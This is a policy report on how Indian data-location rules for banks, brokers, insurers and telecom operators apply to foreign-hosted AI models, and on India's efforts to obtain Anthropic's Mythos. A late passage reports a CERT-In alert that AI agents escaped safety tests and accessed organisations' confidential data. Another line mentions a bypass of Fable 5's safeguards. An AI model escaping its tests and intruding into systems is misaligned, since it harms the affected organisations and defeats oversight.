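The Directions set a slower pace for finding flaws than CERT-In's guide. Banks must scan critical customer-facing systems for vulnerabilities at least every six months and have testers try to break into them at least once a year. They must install patches in a "timely manner", which could mean 12 hours or several weeks. A bank could meet these minimums and still fall far short of what CERT-In recommended in May.

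The July Directions also repealed earlier RBI instructions on cybersecurity and IT governance, and a separate circular lists the repealed instructions. The April advisory on AI still stands as a separate document only if it is not on that list.

### AI policy and the proposed law

India's general AI policy required even less of companies. MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary and rely mainly on existing laws, such as the Information Technology Act and the data protection act. They did not call for a separate AI law at that stage. They also proposed AIGEG, the coordinating group, and TPEC, the expert committee, both of which MeitY had set up by late April 2026. Neither body is known to have published a rule on where AI models must run.

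The government had made some binding rules about AI, but they did not cover whether a bank could send a loan file to a model abroad. In February 2026 it amended its rules for online platforms to require labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video.

Another proposed change to the rules for platforms could matter more to the status of advisories. Khaitan & Co notes that, under draft amendments, compliance with official advisories and clarifications would become part of those rules. This would turn some guidance into an obligation for the companies the rules cover. Banks and brokers would be less affected, because their own regulators can already give them orders.

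On 11 June a minister spoke publicly about a law on AI. No such law appears to have been enacted by early December, and the RBI does not appear to have issued separate binding Directions on AI either.

A hosting requirement for banks would not need a new law from Parliament. The RBI issued its July Directions under decades-old banking law, and it already had rules on where companies keep payment data. It could probably use the same powers to require banks to buy only AI services hosted on servers in India. SEBI could try something similar for brokers and exchanges under section 11(1). An AI law would be more useful for regulating companies that no financial regulator supervises, or for placing duties directly on developers such as Anthropic.

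## Older Indian rules on where data is kept and processed

The RBI has controlled where companies keep Indian payment data since 2018, and brokers, insurers, telecom operators and ministries have separate data location rules. Officials wrote these rules with databases, payment networks and rented servers in mind. The rules now determine whether an Indian organisation may send data to an AI model abroad, which depends heavily on the kind of data.

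Suppose the bank in Pune wants a model to do three jobs: search payment records for signs of fraud, draft replies to customers' letters, and check the bank's own source code, which contains no customer data. No single law covers all three. The fewest rules apply to where the bank may send its source code, although the code could do the most harm if misused.

| Rule | Data | Location | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
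| RBI payment-data order | Payment records | Storage only in India; limited processing abroad | October 2018 |
| RBI outsourcing Directions | Data that commercial banks give to suppliers | No general duty to process in India | November 2025; older IT contracts by April 2026 |
| SEBI cloud framework | Anything a covered securities firm puts in a public cloud | Storage and processing in India | March 2023; older projects by March 2024 |
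| Insurance records rules | Policies and claims | Storage in India | Since 2015 |
| Telecom licence | Subscribers' accounts and user information | No transfer abroad, with exceptions for roaming | While the licence lasts |
| CERT-In directions | System logs | 180 days of logs in India, relaxed by later guidance | June 2022 |
| Data protection Act | Digital personal data | Transfer allowed unless the government restricts it | May 2027 |

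### Payment records

The RBI's order of 6 April 2018 gave payment companies six months to store all their payment system data only in India. In June 2019, the RBI published *Storage of Payment System Data* to answer the companies' many questions, according to The Week's *Data related to payments to be stored only in India* (2019).

The order applies to every bank operating in India, because each runs or takes part in a payment system. It also covers the gateways and outside vendors that help with payments, though the licensed payment company is responsible if they break it. The data it covers includes customers' names and Aadhaar numbers, account details, passwords and PINs, and the time and amount of each transaction.

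There are a few exceptions. If a payment crosses the border, the company may also keep a copy of the data on the Indian part abroad. Foreign banks that already had permission to store banking data abroad may continue to do so, except for data on payments within India. An overseas regulator can receive data if the RBI approves.

The most important exception is that RBI places "no bar on processing of payment transactions outside India", provided the company deletes the data abroad and brings it back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. Dutta reported in *RBI warns of risks from cross-border outsourcing of IT services* that the central bank was considering requiring payments to be processed in India in 2022, but its published answers still allow processing abroad.

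This works well for a card network whose computers abroad approve a purchase and then delete the details, but much less well for an AI model. The 24 hours start when the payment is processed, so if a bank wants a model to review last month's transfers, the deadline will have passed weeks before the model receives them. On a literal reading, the bank could not send those records abroad.

The bank's lawyers could argue that the deadline only limits storage, since the RBI does not define storage or discuss temporary copies. On that reading, a machine in Oregon that held a payment record in memory for a few seconds, returned an answer and kept nothing would not have stored the record outside India. For later tasks such as chargebacks, where a customer disputes a card payment, the RBI says only that companies can access the data from India, where they store it.

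The argument fails if the AI company keeps its customers' requests for a month to look for misuse, since payment data would then be stored in a log abroad. A bank that wanted to rely on the argument would need a contract under which the AI company keeps nothing, and some way to prove that the company complies. It would also have to persuade an auditor, because payment companies must obtain a report on their data storage from an auditor approved by CERT-In.

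Masking names and account numbers does not solve the problem either, because the amount, time and transaction reference are also payment data, and fraud detection requires most of them.

The loan file from earlier sections may come under a similar rule. The RBI's Digital Lending Directions of May 2025, which cover loans made through apps and websites, require lenders to store the data on servers in India. If lenders process it abroad, they must delete it there within 24 hours of processing. This wording is easier to apply to a model because the 24 hours start when the model processes the data.

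### The RBI's outsourcing rules

For most other bank data, the rules on suppliers matter more than any rule on location. The Reserve Bank of India reissued them on 28 November 2025, when it consolidated many of its instructions. SCC Online's *RBI’s Comprehensive Framework of 244 Directions* describes parallel sets for other kinds of lender, such as small finance banks and cooperative banks. New IT contracts had to comply immediately. Existing ones had until their renewal or 10 April 2026, whichever came first. The April date was three days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

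These Directions allow banks to use IT suppliers abroad. The bank must monitor the political and legal situation in the supplier's country, state which country's law governs the contract, and plan how it would end the arrangement. It must keep its records available even if the supplier goes bankrupt, and both the bank and the RBI must be able to inspect the supplier. The supplier must report cyber incidents quickly enough for the bank to tell the RBI within six hours of the supplier detecting them.

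IT contracts must provide for "storage of data only in India (as applicable) as per extant regulatory requirements". The words "as applicable" limit this term to data that another rule already requires to be kept in India, such as payment records, so it is not a general localisation rule. The term does not mention processing. Elsewhere the RBI tells banks to consider the risks when a cloud company stores or processes data in several locations, which suggests that locations outside India can be lawful.

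The bank must first work out whether an AI service counts as outsourcing under the IT chapter. That chapter covers cloud computing, but exempts software bought on subscription and off-the-shelf products that need little or no customisation. A standard chatbot subscription for the marketing team might be exempt, but the same model connected to the bank's customer database looks much more like a cloud service.

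The chapter also applies only to "material" outsourcing. A service is material if a failure or break-in could significantly affect the bank's business, or if the theft of customer information could have a material effect on customers. A service that reads thousands of letters from customers would probably meet this test. The lawyers Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026) say in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the national AI guidelines' expectations about vetting foundation models and cloud companies align with existing outsourcing duties in banking, telecoms and insurance.

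Where the chapter applies, the bank must control the encryption keys for data it holds in the cloud's containers. This protects stored files from the cloud company's staff but gives little protection during ordinary inference, when the supplier's machine decrypts the data. The Directions do not explain how a bank should apply the requirement to a model that someone else runs.

A separate chapter covers outsourced financial services, including document processing and back-office work. It would apply if the bank hired a foreign firm to handle its correspondence and that firm used a model. The bank does not need the RBI's permission to outsource this work, even to a firm abroad, but all original records must remain in India. The bank must also ensure that processing in another country does not by itself give that country's regulator access to the bank's Indian data or give its courts jurisdiction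 over the bank's Indian operations.

No contract can bind a foreign court, so the bank can only choose a country whose courts are unlikely to make that claim. Moving the processing to Mumbai would satisfy the condition, but an American supplier would still be subject to the CLOUD Act.

Banks also cannot outsource certain decisions, including whether to approve a loan. A supplier's model may summarise a loan file for the clerk in Pune, but the bank must make the decision itself, wherever the model runs.

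### SEBI's stricter rule for cloud services

Brokers have much less freedom. SEBI (2023) issued a framework for cloud services that covers exchanges, clearing corporations, depositories, brokers, mutual funds and three other categories of firm. Under it, these firms' data in the cloud "should reside/be processed within the legal boundaries of India", and the firms must ensure this at all times. The framework took effect on 6 March 2023 for new projects, and firms already using cloud services had a year to comply.

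The framework covers logs and any other information about the firm "in any form", which includes a broker's source code even if it contains no customer names. A broker that sent its code to a model in Oregon would break a rule that does not apply to a bank doing the same thing.

SEBI does not mention AI models, but a hosted model fits its description of "software as a service", in which a customer uses a company's cloud application through a browser or a program interface. For such services, a firm must choose a supplier that runs the application and handles the data only in data centres approved by MeitY. The centres also need a valid audit from the government testing body STQC or an equivalent agency.

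For investors incorporated outside India, firms must keep the original data easily accessible in India, which implies that a copy may go abroad. The other exception is for private clouds, which serve a single organisation. SEBI treats them as if they were on the firm's own premises, so the older cybersecurity and outsourcing circulars that cover the firm apply instead. A large broker could use a private cloud to run an open model after downloading its weights.

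SEBI says the location rule is meant to preserve its right to inspect a firm's data and its powers of search and seizure. This is a good argument for keeping records and logs in India, but a weaker one for running inference there, because once a model has answered and its operator has deleted the text, nothing is left on the machine to seize. SEBI still chose to cover processing as well as storage, and brokers have to comply with both requirements.

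Using a server in India may still not be enough, because SEBI wants firms to encrypt data at rest, in motion and in use. A broker that switched to a Mumbai data centre would still have to explain how it protected the data during inference. Some newer chips partly address this through confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor. SEBI does not say whether this would meet its requirement.

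A second set of SEBI rules, the Cybersecurity and Cyber Resilience Framework of August 2024, has caused some confusion. It included its own clauses on data localisation, but SEBI put these on hold on 31 December 2024 for further consultation after firms had commented on them. They were still on hold in August 2025, according to SEBI's *Technical Clarifications to Cybersecurity and Cyber Resilience Framework (CSCRF)* (2025).

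SEBI's hold on data localisation does not appear to suspend all of its location rules. The August 2025 circular marks data localisation as on hold but lists compliance with the cloud circular separately, with no such mark. The safer reading is that the 2023 cloud rule still binds.

The same circular covers firms with two regulators, such as the many banks that also act as custodians or hold shares electronically for customers. SEBI applies its cyber framework, including the cloud rule, only to systems that such a bank uses solely for securities business. Systems that the bank also uses for its ordinary business come under SEBI's inspection only if the main regulator's audits leave them out. The bank in Pune could therefore send two similar letters from the same customer through systems with different location rules.

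### Insurers and telecom operators

Insurers have had to keep their policy and claims records in Indian data centres since 2015. The rule covers storage but leaves open whether insurers may use a model hosted abroad to process a copy of a claim.

The insurance regulator, IRDAI, also issued cybersecurity guidelines on 8 April 2026, the day after the Mythos announcement. They apply from the financial year that began that month, according to Informist's *Revised Guidelines IRDAI issues revised rules on information cybersecurity effective FY27* (2026). TaxGuru notes that they replaced a 2023 version and cover both insurers and intermediaries such as brokers. Individual insurance agents are exempt, according to Informist.

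Bahukhandi (2026) explains in *AI Regulation In India* that insurers must classify their data by sensitivity, encrypt confidential information and supervise their suppliers, all of which affects how they can use AI. IRDAI had also asked insurers to assess their exposure to attacks that use AI, but the insurance rules did not yet include a separate code for AI.

Security Boulevard's *irdai 2026 cybersecurity guidelines for insurance companies* (2026) lists the use of cloud companies approved by MeitY among the requirements. If this is right, an insurer could buy access to a model from its developer only if the developer ran it on an approved cloud. This is a trade site's checklist, so it is weak evidence for how strict the official requirement is. The checklist also mentions a "comply or explain" system, which may let insurers do things differently if they can justify it.

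The standard Unified Licence forbids telecom operators to transfer subscribers' accounting information or user information to any person or place outside India. There are exceptions for international roaming and billing, and for foreign subscribers roaming on an Indian network.

The word "transfer" makes this rule stricter than the RBI's payment rule. An operator that sends a subscriber's bill to a model abroad has transferred it, even if the company running the model deletes it seconds later. Because the licence also mentions any "person" abroad, hosting the model in India might not be enough unless the operator also prevents the supplier's engineers in California from reading the requests.

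The licence condition does not cover network software that holds no subscriber data, though other security conditions in the licence may apply. The government is replacing these licences with authorisations under the Telecommunications Act 2023, so an operator that has moved to the new system has to check the terms of its authorisation.

### Logs and government clouds

CERT-In's binding directions of April 2022 apply across all these sectors. Companies and government bodies must keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days "within the Indian jurisdiction" and hand them over when they report an incident or when CERT-In orders it. The agency later relaxed the location requirement in published answers, which said organisations could also store logs abroad if they could produce them within a reasonable time.

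The rule does not stop a bank from using a model in another country, but if something goes wrong, the bank will need to show what it sent and when. CERT-In did not say whether a log must include the full text of a request to an AI model or only a record that somebody made one. A full copy would help investigators but give the bank another store of customer data to protect.

Ministries follow different rules, because MeitY approves cloud companies for government use. Approved data centres have to be in India and pass an STQC audit. The government expects ministries to buy cloud services from the approved list, or they can use the government's own data centres. Foreign-owned companies can qualify, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all won approval.

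MeitY approves particular services and data centres rather than whole companies. A ministry that wants to use a new AI service therefore has to check that the approval covers the service and every data centre that may handle its requests. Amazon's India service for Claude can use either Mumbai or Hyderabad, according to Business Standard, so the data centres in both cities would need approval. Brokers have to make the same check under SEBI's cloud framework.

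The Public Records Act 1993 forbids taking public records out of India without the central government's approval, except for official purposes. Parliament wrote it with paper files in mind. A ministry could argue that sending a file to a foreign model to be summarised is an official purpose, but few civil servants would want to be the first to rely on that argument.

### Personal data in general

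Indian law has no general requirement to keep or process personal data in the country, as Business Standard noted in October 2026. A 2018 draft of India's data protection law would have required companies to keep at least one copy of most personal data on a server in India, but Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023 without that requirement.

Section 16 of the Act lets companies transfer personal data abroad by default, but the central government can restrict transfers to countries it names. It is not known to have named any. Stricter sector rules still apply, so a bank cannot use the Act to avoid the RBI's order on payment data.

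The 2025 Rules also let the government set conditions on making transferred data available to a foreign state or its agencies. The government can also bar "significant data fiduciaries", a class of large or sensitive data users that it designates, from sending certain kinds of personal data abroad. A committee has to recommend which kinds.

The power over foreign states is the closest thing in Indian law to a response to the CLOUD Act. The government could, for example, require companies to keep Indian customers' data away from suppliers that might have to give it to a foreign agency. That might exclude an American supplier in Mumbai but allow a foreign one with no American ties. But the government would first have to issue an order, and the order would create a difficult conflict for any supplier bound by both Indian and American law.

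Companies have until May 2027 to comply fully with the Act, according to Bahukhandi. Until then, rules from 2011 cover sensitive personal data, which includes bank account and card details. Companies can transfer this data abroad if the recipient gives it the same level of protection and either the customer has consented or the transfer is necessary for a contract.

The new Rules will require security measures wherever the data goes, including to servers in India. Bahukhandi quotes the minimum list, which includes encryption or masking, control over who can use the computers, a contract requiring the supplier to protect the data, and logs kept for a year.

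### The bank's three jobs

The payment records are the hardest to send abroad. A bank that stored them in India but used a foreign data centre for inference would be relying on an untested reading of the RBI's order, and any log the supplier kept abroad would undermine that arrangement. Inference in India on a foreign company's cloud would satisfy the location rule, as long as the supplier's logs and backups also stayed in the country. The bank would not need an Indian-owned cloud or its own copy of the model's weights, though either would work. It would still need a contract that met the outsourcing Directions.

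A bank needs to sort customers' *letters* by content. If a customer complains about a rude cashier or asks about opening hours, the bank can use a model abroad, subject to the outsourcing rules, the law on personal data and a suitable contract. It can use any of the four hosting arrangements for such letters.

If a customer writes to a bank to ask why a transfer failed, the customer's description of the transfer may not count as payment data under the RBI's payment rule, since the bank did not gather it as part of a payment message. But the rule applies once the bank's software attaches the transaction record so that the model can explain what happened. If the letter is about shares and the bank handles it on a system it uses only for securities business, SEBI's cloud rule requires an approved data centre in India, unless the model runs on a private cloud.

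In principle, the bank could build software to sort the letters before any went to a model abroad. But some letters would cover several subjects, and the software would sometimes make mistakes. Sending everything to a model in India would be simpler and probably cost less than defending those mistakes to two regulators. Banks therefore have a good practical reason to want local inference, even though no rule requires it for most of their letters.

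Source code without customer data falls outside the RBI's payment order and the data protection Act. The outsourcing Directions may cover a continuing service that tests a bank's software, particularly if a leak could disrupt the bank's business. They exempt external security reviews and penetration tests, in which a hired team tries to break into the bank's systems. So the Directions' IT chapter might cover a bank's own subscription to a model but not an outside auditor's use of the same model for a single review. None of these rules would require the model to run in India.

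The bank would first have to check that the code was free of customer data. Programmers sometimes copy real account numbers into test files or leave passwords in the code, and a real payment record in a test file could make the 2018 order apply. If the code belonged to a system used only for securities business, SEBI's cloud rule could apply even after the bank had removed all customer data.

With those checks done, all four hosting arrangements would satisfy the location rules for ordinary banking code. The RBI's April advice to use AI security tools only through approved and controlled arrangements would still matter. But if Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to the bank that spring, the older rules would probably have let the bank send its code to an American data centre. The officials who wanted sovereign hosting were asking for more than the law required for the job Mythos does best.

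## Indian access to Mythos and the testing of Indian software

Indian payment companies asked Anthropic for access to Mythos within ten days of its announcement. Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications, which owns the payment app Paytm, wanted to test their own systems with the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Nothing in the coverage suggests that any of them made hosting in India a condition.

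Vijay Shekhar Sharma, One97's chief executive, described an "urgent call" to find out when Anthropic would draw up a second list of companies. Anthropic asked what One97 would do with the model, according to Mobile World Live's *India fintechs scramble for access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026). The question was fair because a tool that finds security flaws in Paytm's software would also find them in a competitor's.

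Reuters' *India's central bank in talks with global regulators* (2026) reported on 22 April that the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, was also seeking early access with a few banks. One source doubted that they would get it. Anthropic ran Mythos on tightly controlled servers in the United States, and the source thought it could be hard to run tests on local data in a foreign jurisdiction. Other sources said the RBI would insist that any analysis of Indian customers' data comply with its localisation rule. People close to the central bank were therefore already worried about location two weeks before Moneycontrol reported the request for sovereign hosting.

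By the end of April Nasscom, the trade body for India's technology companies, had asked Anthropic to include it in Project Glasswing, the Free Press Journal reported. The government focused on critical infrastructure rather than lobbying for individual companies, and specifically requested access for CERT-In, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026), which retells an Economic Times story.

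Anthropic told the Indian authorities that the US government would decide whether and when to share Mythos with any company or country. Officials described this answer to Bloomberg Government in late May. By then India's Ministry of External Affairs was leading the talks with Washington. Sergio Gor, the US ambassador, confirmed that his government was looking at some of India's requests, but he would not discuss specifics.

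One person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that India wanted Mythos in a secure set-up, "preferably based within the country". The government had already chosen a facility for testing the model with sensitive data, and had shortlisted sectors and experts. This partly clarifies the May request, since it shows that at least some officials wanted Mythos itself hosted in India, though apparently they did not insist on it.

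### Testing without Mythos

In May, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) were testing their software with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, because they had no access to Mythos. Infosys was mainly trying to write patches for Finacle, its banking software, which financial firms around the world use. Infosys also runs India's service-tax system, and TCS runs the passport system. CERT-In was separately testing Aadhaar and the government's login systems. The officials who described these tests to Bloomberg Government did not say which model CERT-In used.

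Testing software for vulnerability to Mythos is less reliable without Mythos itself. Opus 4.7 can find some of the flaws that the stronger model would find, and attackers can't exploit the ones Infosys repairs. But if Opus 4.7 finds no flaws in a program, that is only weak evidence that Mythos would find none.

Finacle was a sensible place to start because Infosys can search it thoroughly for flaws, and one patch protects every bank that installs it. If the bank in Pune runs Finacle, it may not have the complete source code, and without that it could not search the software thoroughly with any model.

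For the tests, Infosys and TCS were probably sending code to a model abroad, because Anthropic did not yet serve Claude from India. The officials mentioned a "secure environment" but did not explain what it was. If the code did leave the country, two of India's largest software companies had accepted the risk of sending code abroad for at least part of their work, while officials were arguing that AI in sensitive sectors could not run on foreign infrastructure.

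Infosys also had a commercial motive. Its chief executive, Salil Parekh, told analysts in April that Mythos was exposing more vulnerabilities than people had thought possible, and that helping clients with them could bring in new work. Neither company is known to have published its test results.

### Early access in June

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, a programme that gave its members access to Mythos Preview. A few of the new members were Indian. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) cites sources who told the news agency PTI that there were fewer than ten, including both government agencies and private firms.

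Officials said the Indian members were in cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance but would not name them. According to MyInd, one official said Anthropic had asked the new members to keep quiet for a couple of days and would then publish their names. No public list of the Indian members is known.

The large Indian IT services companies were not among the new partners. This is surprising, because Anthropic said that many of these partners were vendors whose code many other organisations rely on, a description that fits Infosys and Finacle well. Nasscom had made much the same argument to Anthropic. Every member had to meet strict security standards, but there is no evidence that the Indian companies failed to meet them, and nobody has publicly explained their absence.

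It is also unclear how much access the government had. In June, officials expected selected public bodies, possibly including CERT-In, to receive Mythos Preview. SuperKalam's *Key cybersecurity agencies set to get access to Anthropic's Mythos*, a summary for civil service candidates, lists CERT-In and three other bodies, including the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre. Yet on 3 July, S. Krishnan of MeitY said India was still talking to the US about joining Project Glasswing (Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026)).

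The most likely explanation is that the US order of June 2026 interrupted the plan. At the end of that month, Washington let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only for "certain trusted partners", according to IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). Gupta's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) identifies these partners as the original Glasswing participants. No Indian organisation was among the participants named in April. It isn't clear whether the Indian members who joined in June could keep using the older Mythos Preview.

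Meanwhile the RBI wanted banks to assess the threat from Mythos by 30 June. Kawale and Panda (2026), in *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30*, and the newsletter All About Fintech both report this deadline. Nearly all of the banks had to make the assessment without ever having been able to try Mythos.

Indian officials also wanted some assurance that access would last. "We can't have abrupt cut-offs," Krishnan said, according to the news agency ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should ask for the treatment an ally gets, or at least for transparent rules, rather than settle for access at Washington's discretion.

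### CERT-In's war room

By July CERT-In had set up its own testing facility, which Krishnan described as a sandbox or "war room". A sandbox is an isolated system where engineers can run suspect code without endangering live services. CERT-In's engineers used AI models already available to them to look for vulnerabilities in software code and fix them. They were also working out secure procedures for this work, so Krishnan called it a "dry run" for Mythos (*India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost*). The sandbox may be the facility that New Delhi had chosen by May, though no report confirms this.

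Rehearsing makes sense because, after a model reports a flaw, somebody has to confirm that it is real, find whoever maintains the software, write a patch and check that the patch breaks nothing. CERT-In can practise these steps with a weaker model. Companies also need to prepare. Jaishiv Prakash of Gartner told Entrepreneur India that finding and classifying data, cleaning it up and modernising access controls often takes more effort than connecting the AI.

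Krishnan said the facility was helping the government deal with a significant proportion of software vulnerabilities, but he did not say how many flaws had been found or fixed, so its effectiveness is hard to judge. He also did not name the models. Gupta calls them only "alternative frontier AI models", so it is unknown whether they were American services, open models on CERT-In's own machines, or both.

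Krishnan gave three reasons why old flaws survive in widely used software: the people responsible think them unimportant, find them too expensive to fix, or have never noticed them. A better model directly helps only with the unnoticed flaws. Dealing with the others takes money and staff, which is perhaps why he was also encouraging government departments to set aside at least 15 per cent of their IT budgets for cybersecurity. Aryan (2026) reported in *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* that the central government was also planning a single, coordinated response.

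### What "60 to 70 per cent" means

Krishnan's best-known claim is that the substitutes offer 60 to 70 per cent of what Mythos can do, but reports differ on what he was measuring. Gupta quotes him as telling an industry summit that the other models were "currently around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". According to Prokerala's coverage of the same summit, he said that existing models could carry out 60 to 70 per cent of the testing exercise.

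These claims are very different. If most of the testing is easy, a model could do most of it and still be very poor at finding the kinds of flaws that made Mythos famous. No report mentions a benchmark behind either version, or says whether he was comparing the substitutes to Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

The published tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview show how much such a percentage depends on what one counts.

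| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 as a share of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in AISI's simulated company network | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 | 73% |
| Full takeovers of that network | 0 | 3 in 10 attempts | 0% |
| Working exploits for flaws in Firefox | 2 | 181 | About 1% |

CERT-In could use newer models than Opus 4.6 by July, so the table does not refute Krishnan, but it suggests that his figure is a rough impression. The figure of 60 to 70 per cent could be about right for finding flaws, which matters most to a defender, but a weaker model might fall far short of that at writing exploits.

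Exploits are also useful to defenders, though less than to attackers. A bank with overworked staff that receives 200 reports of possible flaws needs to know which are dangerous, and a working exploit shows that a flaw is. If a model can't write exploits, the staff have to do more of the sorting themselves.

### Who has access now

IT Ministry sources confirmed on 3 November that CERT-In has access to Mythos and said the agency would start experimenting with it, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. The confirmation came more than six months after the government's talks with Anthropic began.

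The sources stressed caution. "We will slowly route anything we want to test," they said, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem." Anthropic had released at least two successors to Mythos Preview by then, and the sources did not say which version CERT-In had. They also did not disclose the price, the usage limits, how long the access would last, or where the model ran. The word "route" is weak evidence that CERT-In sends material to a service operated by someone else.

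A summary at the top of the Free Press Journal article adds that the agency is using limited datasets in an isolated environment. The PTI report below it doesn't mention this, so the summary may be wrong. Even if it is right, the software being tested could be in an isolated environment in Delhi while the model runs in the United States.

The few organisations that joined in June have not described their results or confirmed that they still have the model. NPCI is not reported to have received Mythos, although Mathrubhumi reported that it was later building an AI platform on ordinary Claude models. Security professionals in India might also qualify for Mythos 5.1 through Anthropic's checks, but none is publicly known to have used it.

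Two claims that India had banned such models look false. One is a report that MeitY had told ministries not to deploy cybersecurity models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which the government's Press Information Bureau called fake in July (Webindia123's *PIB Fact Check debunks report of MeitY advisory against OpenAI, Anthropic use* (2026)). The other is an undated Regulation Asia headline, *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Security Fears*. No known RBI order supports it, and it seems inconsistent with officials' statements in June that Indian financial organisations had received access.

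### Whether a defender needs the model nearby

A defender can benefit from a model hosted in another country. Glasswing's first members used Mythos Preview as an online service and found thousands of serious flaws. The Indian members appear to have joined on the same terms, since nobody has reported a Mythos server in India.

Hosting the model in a country does not guarantee access to it either. In April, the main American civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, had no access to Mythos Preview, although other US agencies were using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic and the US government decided who could use the model, and could have turned down the bank in Pune just as easily if the servers had been in Mumbai.

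The worry Reuters reported in April about testing on local data abroad is partly avoidable. Suppose the bank puts a copy of its payment program in a sealed container on its own machine in Pune and fills it with invented customers. The model, running in Oregon, sends a request to read a file or try an input. Software in Pune carries it out and returns the result as text. The live system and the real customers' records never leave the bank, so the RBI's localisation rule does not apply.

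Even when the customer data is invented, testing with a model hosted abroad sends all the source code the model reads out of India, along with every clue about where the program fails. The government may reasonably refuse to send Aadhaar's code to a foreign company at all, and it would then have to use a model hosted in India or go without one. Some tests also need real data, for instance when a fault appears only in old, messy records. For work like this, the officials' preference for an Indian facility was well founded, provided they also controlled who ran it.

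Krishnan attributed the long wait to the formal approval process and American export restrictions, and Anthropic referred India to Washington. None of the officials who explained the delay blamed it on hosting, so dropping the request for Indian servers might not have brought access any sooner.

### Sending code abroad or waiting

If a bank that has a choice waits for a model hosted in India, an attacker may find a flaw in its software first. If it uses a model abroad now, someone may steal the report of the flaw before the bank fixes it. Either way, an attacker would know about an unfixed flaw, so the damage is similar and the comparison depends mostly on how long each risk lasts.

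Suppose the wait is 190 days, about as long as CERT-In's, and the bank patches within five days of getting a report. Waiting would then be safer only if a leak were more than 38 times as likely on any given day as an attacker finding the flaw. If the bank took 60 days to patch, a leak would have to be only about three times as likely. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that how quickly a bank patches its software matters as much as the country its model runs in.

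The calculation leaves out some risks that favour waiting. One leak could expose hundreds of flaws at once, and stolen source code stays useful to an attacker even after the bank has fixed every flaw on the list. A foreign intelligence agency might also be able to obtain the reports much more easily than a criminal could. A bank can limit the damage by sending its code in small batches and repairing each before sending the next. CERT-In's plan to route material slowly would also limit the damage, but it would leave the rest of the code unchecked for longer.

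Attackers, however, did not have to wait for approval, and the longer the negotiations lasted, the more likely they were to get a model equivalent to Mythos. The Takshashila Institution's *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, a policy brief from May, warns that if malicious actors got Mythos or an equivalent, the disruption might severely test India's existing defences.

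Attackers do not always need a model as capable as Mythos. On 15 October CERT-In warned that AI agents had got into organisations' systems and reached confidential data. Some of the agents had escaped from AI companies' safety tests and criminals were running others, but both kinds used old, well-known security gaps, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026). The affected organisations learned of the access only when the AI provider told them, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026).

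An ordinary Claude model or older scanning software could probably have found many such gaps in April. An Indian bank with the same weaknesses could repair them and improve its monitoring without Mythos or new servers in India.

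## The US order of June 2026 that cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after a few Indian organisations joined Project Glasswing, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans. Indian officials had wanted the models hosted on servers in India partly because a foreign government had power over the supplier, and the order is a real case for testing whether such servers would have helped.

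Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a private letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday in Washington, nearly 3 a.m. on Saturday in India. He told the company to apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it failed to comply, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report.

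The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Under American export law, an Indian engineer working in Texas on a temporary visa counts as foreign, but a permanent resident does not.

Lutnick had formally imposed a licence requirement, not a ban, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. One company's account can serve thousands of employees, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the requirement might also cover indirect use through a firm's internal tools and automated agents. Anthropic's other models remained available. The older Mythos Preview was apparently outside the order, since the letter named only the two new models.

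The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was.

Lawyers call this kind of order an "is-informed" letter. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, immediately impose a licence requirement on one company without publishing a rule. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model.

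### How the models came back

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Commerce clears a list of trusted organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the control | Commerce lifts the control |
| 1 July | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own services | Back for a set of US organisations; talks continue about other partners |

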